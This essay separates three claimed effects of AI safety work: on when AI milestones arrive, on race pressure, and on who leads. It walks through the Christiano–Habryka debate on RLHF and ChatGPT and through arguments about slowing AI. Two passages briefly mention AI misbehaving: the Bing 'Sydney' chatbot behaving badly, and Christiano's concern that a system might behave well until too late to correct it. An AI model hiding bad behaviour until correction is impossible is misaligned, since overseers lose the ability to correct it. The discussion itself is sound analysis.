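# Has AI Safety Work Sped Up AI, Intensified the Race, or Changed Who Leads? How to Tell the Three Effects Apart

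## Three effects behind one accusation

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, funders, organisations and company founders who act out of concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many effective altruists came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers facing humanity.

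Some people in the movement write papers or lobby governments. Others work for frontier developers, the companies and state projects whose AI models are among the most capable, and a few founded one. Anthropic is the clearest example. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Most of their early staff came from the safety movement. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the first day's trading valued it at about $1.76 trillion, and more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters.

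Critics, some of them insiders, accuse people who feared AI of speeding up its development. Ngo (2026), who worked as a researcher at both DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory) and OpenAI, argues in the history *What just happened?* that "alignment" researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, played a major role in making AI more capable at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the related complaint that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies. That complaint is about independence, and it could be true even if nobody had sped up AI.

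The usual charge is that safety-minded people made the AI race start earlier, run faster and grow more intense. Defenders often reply that it matters who leads. These are different claims that need different evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the rest.

### The acts in dispute

Four kinds of act come up again and again:

- Research on training models from human feedback: in 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published a method in which people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs and training then favours the kind they prefer. Developers later used it to turn raw text predictors into usable chatbots.
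- Money and staff for OpenAI: the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, and Amodei, then a safety researcher there, led the push to build its much larger language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.
- The founding of Anthropic, which added a frontier developer, with early money from donors who also fund safety work.
- Public warnings that stressed how powerful AI would be, and so may have attracted people who wanted that power.

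The warnings are the hardest of these to assess. Ngo compares them to those of a hypothetical group in 1905 that sees a great war coming and talks so much about the devastation of modern weapons that several powers open new weapons research departments, where some of the group's own leaders then take jobs. The analogy shows how warnings could backfire, but it isn't evidence that they did. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the cynical theory that AI companies talk about danger to boost their stock, arguing that the leaders giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. That is a good argument that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still convince a listener that AI is worth building.

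### Date, pressure and leadership

The date effect of an act is how many months earlier or later it makes a specific AI milestone arrive. The milestone has to be named because "AI came a year sooner" could refer to the first popular chatbot or to transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An act might move the chatbot by a year and transformative AI by a few weeks.

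The pressure effect is how much an act changes developers' incentive to trade safety for speed. Incentives have no natural unit, so an estimate must rely on indicators: how many weeks a developer spends testing a finished model before release, what share of its staff and computing power goes to safety work, and whether it keeps a promise to hold back after a rival goes ahead. These indicators can be ambiguous. A company might cut its testing from ten weeks to four because it feared a competitor, or because it had bought better testing tools. Still, someone can check a claim that testing fell by six weeks and that a company memo mentions the competitor, whereas "it fuelled the race" is too vague to check.

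The leadership effect is how an act changes which developer or country is ahead when someone builds the most dangerous systems. The natural measure is a change in probability, such as a five-percentage-point increase in the chance that Anthropic is ahead at that moment. It helps to add the size of the lead, measured as the time a rival would need to catch up, because even a careful company has very little time for precautions if it leads by only two weeks.

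Whether a leadership effect is good or bad depends on what one thinks of the company that gains. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety". In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. People with these two views could agree exactly on how much some act raised Anthropic's chance of leading, but they would disagree about whether that was good.

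### Three invented cases

In real life the effects usually travel together, which makes it tempting to treat them as one thing. Three made-up cases pull them apart.

Suppose a safety-minded donor pays for a chip factory to open six months ahead of schedule. The factory sells to every developer in the same proportions as before, so everyone's plans move up by six months and transformative AI arrives six months sooner. But the same company leads by the same margin, and nobody has a new reason to skip a test.

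Now suppose that two developers are waiting for chips that will arrive on a fixed day, so that neither can finish its next model before June. A safety group publishes a mistaken report that a foreign project is just behind them. Both had planned ten weeks of safety tests, and both now have a strong reason to make it two. The models still finish training in June, and the same developer is still ahead. What has changed is the pressure. (If the milestone were "the model goes on sale" instead of "the model exists", the date would have moved as well. This is why the milestone has to be explicit.)

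Finally, suppose that developer A will reach some milestone in March and developer B in April. A team of researchers leaves A for B because B is more careful, which delays A by a month and speeds up B by a month. Now B gets there in March and A in April. The move changes only which company leads. The milestone still arrives in March, the gap is still a month, and each company feels its rival is as close as before.

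So showing that an act had one effect doesn't show whether it had the other two. A safety researcher's paper could have made chatbots arrive sooner without making anyone more reckless, and Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals even if its founding sped up AI.

### Henry's essay, claim by claim

People arguing about the movement's record switch quickly between the effects, often within a paragraph. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (Henry, 2026), a blog essay by a long-standing effective altruist, is a good example, partly because it is thoughtful and candid. Henry asks whether being right about AI's importance led the movement to help build what it feared. These are the essay's main steps, each with the effect it concerns.

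| Claim in the essay | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Training from human feedback, which two early effective altruists helped to invent, was essential for building the dangerous systems | Date |
| A small group worked out early that language models improve predictably with size, which made it far less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one | Date |
| Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up while colleagues were sceptical | Date |
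| Americans scaled up to stay ahead of China, and may have "just triggered a race to the finish" | Pressure |
| A Chinese laboratory now has an open model nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at a fraction of the price | Leadership |
| Now that the race is on, it is probably better for the United States to have the edge | Leadership, and what it is worth |
| "Perhaps all this would have happened anyway" | The comparison behind all the rest |

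The essay moves from dates to pressure to leadership, but it reads as a single argument about a single mistake. Its claims about dates also aren't estimates, because calling a technique "essential" describes its role without giving a number of months. If another team would have found the same essential technique half a year later, its early discovery moved the date by half a year at most.

Henry acknowledges this, saying that the counterfactual (what would have happened without the act) is unknown. He leans towards thinking the movement did make a difference, because it isn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models at the time. That is a reasonable point to consider, but it bears far more on timing than on the other two effects. Even if it is right, we still wouldn't know whether the race would have been less intense had it started later.

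The essay's historical parallel can be divided in the same way. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, kept the finding quiet and urged colleagues to do likewise. Once it seemed that Germany was building a bomb, he pressed the American government to build one too. He had first tried to delay the bomb, but when he no longer believed that silence would work, he tried to influence who would lead. Henry's suggestion that the movement should have started with Szilard's first plan depends on the judgement that there was not yet a rival comparable to Germany in the 2010s.

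### The "moderate accelerationists" exchange

The other example is an argument between two people. In 2025 a long essay on the forums where the movement does much of its arguing charged that Anthropic's founders had behaved from the start as "moderate accelerationists". The critic's central claim was that scaling up GPT so fast, and then starting a competitor, each "shortened timelines so much that no other actions taken could compensate". "Timelines" is the field's word for the expected date of very advanced AI, so this is a claim that the founders brought that date forward, and that this outweighs everything else they did. The essay also said that Anthropic had contributed to a race to the bottom, which is a claim about pressure. Its point about leadership was less intuitive. If open accelerationists had been in charge of GPT, it argued, the movement would at least have known where it stood.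 On this view a well-meaning leader can be worse than a plainly reckless one, because people who would oppose the reckless leader let their guard down.

A defender replied in the comments and conceded that releasing GPT-3 had "clearly accelerated timelines with no direct safety benefit" (date). But the defender thought there were indirect benefits in having "AI-risk-aware companies leading the frontier" (leadership). If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had never existed, the defender argued, none of the leading companies would care about the risk (leadership again), and whoever eventually scaled up language models would do it with better and cheaper chips, so everything afterwards would happen faster.

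That last point is consistent with the first because it concerns a different period. The defender's position is that early scaling brought forward the first capable language models by more than it brought forward the truly dangerous ones, which gave researchers more time in between with something real to study. The critic answered that the race after ChatGPT had increased investment in chip production, so hardware kept advancing during that time. This is how competitive pressure can lead to earlier dates, though the critic admitted to having no sound way to model it.

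They also disagreed about what people worried about AI should do with their careers. A common view, which *I Would Have Solved Alignment* describes as perhaps the point with the most consensus, is that such people should leave work that makes AI more capable, because it speeds things up. This advice addresses when AI arrives but not who leads its development. The defender argued that if everyone who worries stays away, the main result is that AI is built by people who worry less, and any slowdown is secondary. The defender also distinguished founders, who had fairly clearly brought AI forward by a significant amount, from one more engineer joining today, whose effect on dates would be tiny. The effects of founding and joining therefore need separate estimates.

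The pair eventually traced their disagreement to safety work at frontier companies, which the critic thought could not succeed and the defender thought was the most promising kind. They therefore valued time and leadership differently, and could have agreed on every fact about GPT-3 and still reached different verdicts.

### What a complete judgement needs

In the comments on Ngo's history, one reader asked for an estimate of the harm from speeding up the race "using numbers instead of just vibes". Sam Marks, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, commented that showing that alignment work accelerated AI was "far from decisive", since almost any real progress on alignment will also make AI easier to sell. Marks wanted the benefits weighed too. Ngo doesn't claim to be confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. Ngo's case rests on whether people who bring about the opposite of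 what they intended deserve trust, which is a fair question but a different one from whether the acceleration did more harm than good.

To judge the consequences of an act, one first needs a counterfactual, because "three months earlier" has to be measured against the date that would have occurred without the act. One then needs to estimate each of the three effects and assign each a value. For dates, this is the value of a month, meaning how much one more month before the milestone reduces catastrophic risk. It is negative if the extra month increases that risk.

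The same effects can amount to net harm or net good, depending on the values assigned to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act brings transformative AI three months closer, leaves pressure unchanged, and makes it five percentage points more likely that the more careful of two developers is in front. Suppose also that each month lost adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and that having the careful developer in front lowers the risk by 4 points. The lost time adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points of risk and the better odds of a careful leader remove 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the act did harm. If each lost month adds half as much risk, the lost time adds only 0.15 points and the act did good.

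Finally, the three effects must be combined without counting anything twice, so they can't always just be added together. Suppose a new competitor scares an older one into buying more chips, and AI arrives two months sooner as a result. Those two months belong to the date effect, and a critic who also blames the founders for them under "fuelling the race" is counting them twice. The pressure effect should include only the harm that would exist even if the date hadn't changed, such as the eight weeks of testing that nobody did.

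## Choosing the act and the world to compare it with

The claim that "the AI safety movement sped up AI" is too broad to check, because the movement has done many things, some of which work against each other. Some members trained language models while others lobbied for a pause. An estimate has to start from one act that a particular person or organisation could have chosen not to do, such as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI or a researcher's decision to take a job.

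What sounds like one act can be several. In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by six weeks and, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of both, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If other research continues, the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait pushes back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, assuming the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. *A 60-day waiting period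 would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The estimated effect of "Anthropic's slowdown" therefore ranges from two days to about five weeks, depending on the act and the milestone.

The next step is to describe the world without the act, including where its people and money would have gone instead.

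### One hire, three comparisons

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He defended the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), while giving a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic destroy humanity's future. Many safety-minded people face the same choice, and the effect of their choice depends heavily on the alternative.

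In an invented case, developer A would reach a milestone on day 100 and its rival B on day 130. A careful researcher could join either developer and would speed it up by two days. The researcher joins A, which now reaches the milestone on day 98 and leads by 32 days.

| What would have happened otherwise | First arrival | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| The job stays empty and the researcher leaves the field | 2 days earlier | 2 days longer |
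| An equally able but less careful person takes the job | No change | No change |
| The researcher works for B and A's job stays empty | 2 days earlier | 4 days longer |

If the alternative was hiring a less careful researcher, the hire moves neither date and only affects how well A does its safety work. That benefit isn't a date, pressure or leadership effect, so the final account should list it separately. This comparison still leaves out where the rejected candidate goes to work. If that person joins B, then B arrives on day 128, and hiring the careful researcher has shortened A's lead by two days.

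People who give opposite career advice are often using different rows of this table. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reports that many safety researchers at AI companies feel that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". They are comparing themselves with their replacements. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, instead compares them with themselves in a different job. He asks them to move to organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. By that comparison, leaving could be right even if the company replaces the researcher immediately, provided the researcher does enough good in the new job. Benton made a similar move, to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

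The comparison should give each alternative a probability, because a critic is tempted to assume the job would have gone unfilled and a defender that it would have gone to a careless successor. If the chances in the table are 20%, 60% and 20%, then on average the hire brings the first arrival forward by 0.8 days and lengthens A's lead by 1.2 days.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Replaceability is the extent to which others would soon have done the same thing anyway. Defenders of safety-minded AI research rely heavily on it, arguing that work changes little if others would soon have done it.

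*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) applied this to training from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano wrote that as models improved, it became increasingly "overdetermined" that people would use the technique, meaning that several separate causes would each have led there. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, arguing that ChatGPT, and RLHF along with it, had brought in a very large sum of new AI investment. Christiano answered that replaceability was "a huge correction term", and that one should ask how much money arrived earlier and by how long. That is a better question whatever the figures turn out to be, because investment that would have come a few months later anyway does not add to the total.

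A few weeks later, the AI safety company Conjecture attacked this whole line of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues first that markets for ideas are inefficient. Few researchers work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they felt little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one person can lie unused for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture says that a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before everyone else. A commenter on the forum copy disputed this, saying that laboratories had discussed the idea many times and adopted it about when models became good enough to benefit, so the delay barely slowed progress. The two sides didn't settle the history, but Conjecture is right that anyone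 who claims "someone would have done it" needs to say when, and that it might have been much later.

Conjecture also argues that because progress looks exponential, a slight push now should make a large difference later. As an argument about dates, this is wrong. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC, then multiplying C by some factor m brings every later threshold forward by ln(m)/k, whether the jump happens early or late. For example, if capability doubles every year, a 10% jump brings every later threshold forward by about seven weeks, even though the gap in capability keeps widening.

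A commenter made this point, noting that under exponential growth, the date moves by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. The same is true in any model where the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has got, because the push only skips progress the field would have made anyway. Conjecture's graph seemed to show a small push with a huge effect only because the push skipped a third to a half of all the time left. Conjecture replied that the graph was meant to give intuition, and that in practice people can't tell how big a push is when they make it. Elsewhere in the discussion, Conjecture makes the stronger argument that a visible advance attracts money and attention the field would not otherwise have received. That would change the growth rate itself, and would need separate evidence.

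Conjecture is right that safety researchers' accelerations accumulate even if each researcher thinks "my contribution is tiny and someone else would have made it". Suppose ten people in the movement could each have made some discovery, and nobody outside it could. The discovery would still arrive on time if any one of them were absent, so each can truthfully claim to have changed nothing, but it would never arrive if all ten were absent. Individual effects can also add up to too much. If a company needed both of its founders, each gets credit for the whole company, and adding their credit together counts the company twice. The comparison should therefore fit the question. Someone deciding whether to take a job should remove only themselves, while someone judging the movement's part in RLHF should remove everyone in the movement who worked on it or would have stepped in.

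Calling work replaceable also means assuming that others would have produced the same thing. Conjecture doubts this for language models as a whole. It thinks the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 settled the field's direction, and that without them researchers might have built smaller, more specialised systems. If so, the early scaling affected what was built as well as when. That is hard to prove or refute, but the more general and profitable a method is, the less plausible it seems that everyone would have missed it for long.

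Finally, Conjecture wants a higher standard of proof for acts that speed up AI. It argues that too many of these acts will happen because they bring money and prestige, and because any one group can go ahead without asking the others. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that the incentives there had felt quite different, with social pressure to work on safety and discomfort about contributing to a disaster. Whoever is right, the higher standard is advice about how much to trust an argument, and it doesn't change the size of the effect.

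### What would show that an act was replaceable

Independent work on the same thing is the best evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Habryka noted that the only other laboratory focused on capabilities to have set up its own RLHF system after GPT-3 was Anthropic, which didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something equally good regardless, but Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety. An RLHF team with no link to the people whose influence was in question would have changed Habryka's mind. That is the right test when the question is about a whole group.

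A technique is also replaceable if a cruder one does nearly the same job, even if nobody would have rediscovered the original. Christiano believed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it on examples of good conversations. Soon afterwards Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which appeared to rely on the next-best method and behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. This seemed to support Habryka's side, but others in the thread thought that Microsoft had trained the chatbot poorly. One product isn't enough to tell whether the method or Microsoft's use of it was at fault.

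For a grant, one would look for other funding offers and ask how soon they would have paid out. For a job, one would look at the runner-up, or at how long similar jobs stay vacant.

What people said at the time is also useful, since developments often look inevitable in hindsight. Habryka recalled earlier conversations in which people defended RLHF research partly by saying that it probably wouldn't happen without them. Anyone who made that argument can't later excuse the harms by saying that RLHF would have happened anyway, because the same counterfactual has to apply to benefits and harms. Christiano denied ever having thought that RLHF would never happen, and said that the value lay in doing it sooner, so that researchers could start on harder problems. That position is consistent, but it reduces the benefit as well as the harm.

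### What changes when AI slows down

Slowing AI is also an act, and it raises the same difficulties in reverse. In 2023 an analyst made the fullest early attempt to separate its effects, posting a list of 22 variables on the movement's forums and later a shorter version for an organised debate about pausing AI. Five of the 22 variables matter most here.

The analyst began with total time, the wait until someone deploys a system that could cause an existential catastrophe. The analyst separately listed time near the end, when models are almost that powerful and each month is more valuable because researchers can study the real problem. An act can lengthen one and shorten the other. Suppose a developer would normally use ten times as much computing power each year for its largest training run, but a rule lets it only double the amount. After two years, it is at 4 times the starting level instead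 of 100. If the rule then lapses, the developer can quickly make up most of the difference, so dangerous AI comes later than it would have, but the time near the end is shorter.

Another variable was whether the slowdown falls mainly on the safer laboratories, which could change who leads. Critics of AI companies also risk slowing the safer laboratories most. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* records the objection that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so that "the reckless ones will get there first".

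The number of laboratories near the frontier mostly affects competitive pressure, since rivals find it harder to slow down together when there are more of them and the gaps between them are smaller. Who influences AI is a question of leadership in a wider sense, which includes governments. The analyst expected states to gain influence over time but wasn't sure whether that would be good.

The analyst then judged several scenarios. In four of them, the date moves in the same direction, but the verdict can reverse from one scenario to another.

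| Scenario | Verdict | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows equally | Great | Later date, more time near the end, nobody's position changes |
| One careful laboratory slows now, alone | Bad | The date barely moves and less careful developers take the lead |
| All leading laboratories slow now | Bad | Later date, but outsiders catch up, which worsens both leadership and pressure |
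| All leading laboratories slow late | Great | Later date, with the extra time where it is worth most |

Slowing now differs from slowing late because the leading laboratories can use up their lead only once. If they are a year ahead of everyone else and use that year to slow down now, the others will catch up, and a second slowdown would put the others in front.

This is a good argument if one can tell early from late. The analyst expected about a year's warning from models with nearly dangerous capabilities. A reader objected that the critical time had already begun with GPT-4. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, a joint slowdown today belongs in the last row of the table. It could also be substantial. *Pacing AI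 via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap on the share of companies' computing power used to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an AI-driven explosion of progress by a year.

The conclusion about one laboratory slowing alone is less certain, because it depends on that laboratory being more careful than whichever one would overtake it. The analyst thought that the leaders of 2023 were "luckily" safety-conscious, but Bengio now says that no company is prepared to build AI safely. If Bengio is right, a change of leader would do much less harm.

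The verdict also assumes that the laboratory falls behind. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows only as much as its lead allows, from "dropping out of the race", where it slows and loses its place. A careful leader is supposed to burn its lead at the right moment. Dropping out leaves the remaining developers free to create the same danger, though Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, notes that it might slightly reduce the pressure on them and would free resources for safety research that everyone can use.

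It also assumes that nobody reacts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who also works at Anthropic, has said that when the danger is unclear, the main question about a pause is what it would accomplish. Governments and rivals might take the announcement as proof that the danger is real, or they might dismiss it and carry on. A full counterfactual has to include these responses, and a small chance of a joint slowdown could outweigh a likely loss of position.

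### How the effects cause one another

Each of the three effects can produce the others:

- More rivals bring the date closer. Habryka worried about ChatGPT partly because it drew Microsoft and Google into a race, and more competitors mean more spending on AI.
- An earlier date can fix the present leaders in place, because challengers and governments have less time to catch up. Delay reshuffles the field, which is good or bad depending on who leads now.
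- A lost lead removes the chance to slow later without falling behind.
- Progress at one laboratory speeds up the rest, since rivals learn from its papers, products and leaks. Helping a careful developer lead can therefore bring the date forward for everyone.

Because these effects are linked, it is easy to count the same harm twice. Classifying each harm by what finally changed, regardless of what set it off, avoids this. The first step is to add up all the months by which the act moved the milestone, including those that came through competition or a lost lead. The next is to hold the new date fixed and ask how much less careful developers have become, which gives the pressure effect. The last is to hold both the date and the level of care fixed and ask who is now more likely to lead.

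Suppose the milestone is the first model that can automate AI research. A is four months ahead, and there is a 50% chance it would use its whole lead to postpone its last training run before the milestone. A new competitor cuts the lead to one month. The expected postponement falls from two months to half a month, so the date effect is a month and a half. If the newcomer also scares the others into buying chips that bring the milestone forward by another month, the total is two and a half months. If A then drops three weeks of tests on the finished model, those weeks count as pressure, because the model already exists and the date doesn't change. If A's chance of being in front falls from 70% to 60%, those ten percentage points count as leadership. The shorter lead isn't counted separately, because the month and a half already includes what A would have done with it.

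## Estimating how far the date moved

Of the three effects, the date effect is the one that people have argued about with actual figures. An estimate takes four steps:

1. Pick a milestone.
2. Estimate the extra money, talent or ideas that the act brought into the field.
3. Subtract whatever would have come anyway. If something would have come later, count it only for the time it arrived early.
4. Convert what remains into weeks.

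If AI progress were proportional to spending, a year with 4% more money would produce 4% more progress. That is about two extra weeks' worth, so every later milestone would arrive about two weeks sooner. But money usually has diminishing returns. If the speed of progress grows with the square root of spending, 4% more money makes the field only about 2% faster, and a year of it brings later milestones forward by about one week.

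Christiano and Habryka went through most of these steps in early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. At first each found the other's view baffling, but they ended up with two estimates that readers can compare.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

After pretraining, its first and longest phase of training, a language model can only continue a text. If a user types a question, it may produce three more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to answer instead. People choose between pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like. It scores each new answer, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The simpler alternative is supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written.

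Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge what a system does and train it towards what they consider good. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as giving the human judges AI assistants. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in problems that would only arise if it worked. Christiano therefore set out to make the basic version work. He also thought researchers would learn more about its failures by building it than by arguing about it.

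Critics objected that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which would hasten dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't yet very important to anyone's revenue, and that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also expected that without RLHF, the field would have made up most of the delay, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed their mistake. If he is right, RLHF moved the date of the first good chatbot by more than it moved the date of transformative AI.

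In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about how much his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI. He thought it had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top ten. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

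### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka started instead from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He guessed that it had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, let alone to the amount invested in the company, because investors were also paying for its other products and the upcoming GPT-4.

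Christiano then asked how much the world was investing in AI altogether. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside large ones such as Google and Microsoft. Much of the argument had arisen because they hadn't stated this total, and Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Against that total, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with.

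That denominator may have been too large, however. Another participant calculated that for four large technology companies to invest $50 billion each in one year, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, assuming a researcher costs $300,000 plus twice that in equipment. Each company's entire staff numbered roughly 100,000–200,000. The participant guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. If that guess and Habryka's figure for the new companies were both right, the total was about $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was nearly 7% of it.

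Christiano then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The square-root rule gives a similar figure for the one-year increase, between half a week and one and a third weeks.

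Christiano said that the answer also depends on how fast investment was already growing. Suppose an act permanently raises spending by 5%. If spending was already doubling every year, the field is less than four weeks ahead of its old spending schedule. If spending was growing by only a quarter each year, the field is more than eleven weeks ahead. Both figures are upper limits on how far the date moved, because new money can't immediately produce more experienced researchers.

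Overall, Christiano estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, mainly because he thought this money was more dangerous than most. He expected a good part of it to go directly towards AGI, whereas most AI investment pays for applications, which he had long guessed sped up AGI a tenth as much per dollar. He therefore multiplied the effect by three to five.

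That multiplier follows from the tenfold guess if all of ChatGPT's money went to AGI research and only 11–26% of other AI money did. If a large part of ChatGPT's money also went to applications, the multiplier should be lower.

Applying the multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka reached 8–16 weeks because he also thought that the new money would attract more money, and that there was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. A 5% chance of a two-year acceleration adds about five weeks to the average, even though the most likely outcome is no acceleration. The upper part of Habryka's range is hard to test because it partly depends on an event that he thought probably hadn't happened.

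### Causes that add up to too much

Christiano also had a complaint that applies to most accusations of this kind. Many things affected AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, the surprising success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the release of GPT-3. If we credit each with an enormous effect, the effects will add up to far more than the variation in investment they are supposed to explain.

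Habryka tried to show that his figure passed this test. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of that variation depends on which products succeed. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano then pointed out that his warning had been too strict, because variances add up but effect sizes do not. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a quantity typically strays from its average. Suppose 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. Their effect sizes sum to $1,000 billion, but the pushes mostly cancel. Each cause has a variance of 10² = 100, so the total variance is 100 × 100 = 10,000, and its square root is 100. Investment therefore typically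 strays by only $100 billion, and a variation of that size leaves room for a hundred $10 billion causes. In Habryka's case, $10 billion accounts for only about 0.6–4% of the variance that products explain, so his estimate was easier to defend than he had thought.

Even with this correction, a critic can't add up only the acts that accelerated AI. If 50 causes in the same example pushed investment up and 50 pushed it down, someone who lists only the first 50 will find $500 billion of acceleration in a year when investment was exactly average. A fair list also includes things that slowed AI down, such as Google's original decision not to scale up language models aggressively, which was on Christiano's list.

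The rule also requires the causes to be independent, and the ones usually cited are not. ChatGPT, for example, couldn't have existed without a model like GPT-3.

### What they still disagreed about

By the end, they agreed on roughly how large the investment was and that the effect was a matter of weeks. The table also shows what each view implies for developing RLHF, which is a separate act from releasing ChatGPT.

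| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | 2–5% of the total | 2–5% of the total, but aimed more directly at AGI |
| Date effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Modest | At least half |
| Date effect of the RLHF work | A few days, for his own part and including early language models | At least 4–8 weeks, before allowing for others developing it later |

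Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about replaceability. Christiano thought that ChatGPT mattered because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have found out at the latest when GPT-4 was released, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the extra money was $10 billion a year and would otherwise have started with GPT-4, ChatGPT added only about $3 billion. Christiano saw this as part of a lasting difference between them, in that he tends to think fundamentals drive technology while Habryka gives more weight to particular events.

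They also disagreed about whether supervised training would have done as well. Christiano had seen comparisons of an OpenAI model tuned with supervised training and its successor, tuned with RLHF, and the differences were real but modest. Habryka thought RLHF was much better at controlling what a chatbot says, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots. After the trouble with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, another participant added that average results on tame tests reveal little about how a product behaves when hostile users try to make it misbehave. That is a good objection to Christiano's evidence, since a large company may withdraw a chatbot because of its worst answers even if its average answer is fine.

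Both men suspected that something else had mattered more than RLHF. Christiano thought the best argument against the safety movement's influence was its involvement in training language models. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than ChatGPT did. A critic who wants to show a large effect on the date should therefore look first at the early scaling of language models, though neither man estimated its effect separately.

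### Did Anthropic's existence cost three to five months?

Later in 2023, a critic on one of the movement's forums gave a much larger estimate, guessing that Anthropic's existence had brought AI forward by three to five months over the previous nine months. The critic was replying to a plan for reducing AI risk that relied partly on a successful, careful AI company.

The critic reasoned that OpenAI and Anthropic had no close rivals but each other in released products, since Google had not been a serious competitor for months. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed after ChatGPT. Because of Anthropic, the critic thought, OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early and added features such as plugins, and it would now have to respond to Anthropic's latest model, which could read very long documents.

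This argument needs two causal links, and both are weak. The first is Anthropic's supposed effect on OpenAI's release dates. Anthropic had no public chatbot when ChatGPT came out, so any pressure must have come from what OpenAI expected Anthropic to release. That is possible, but the critic gave no evidence for the number of months.

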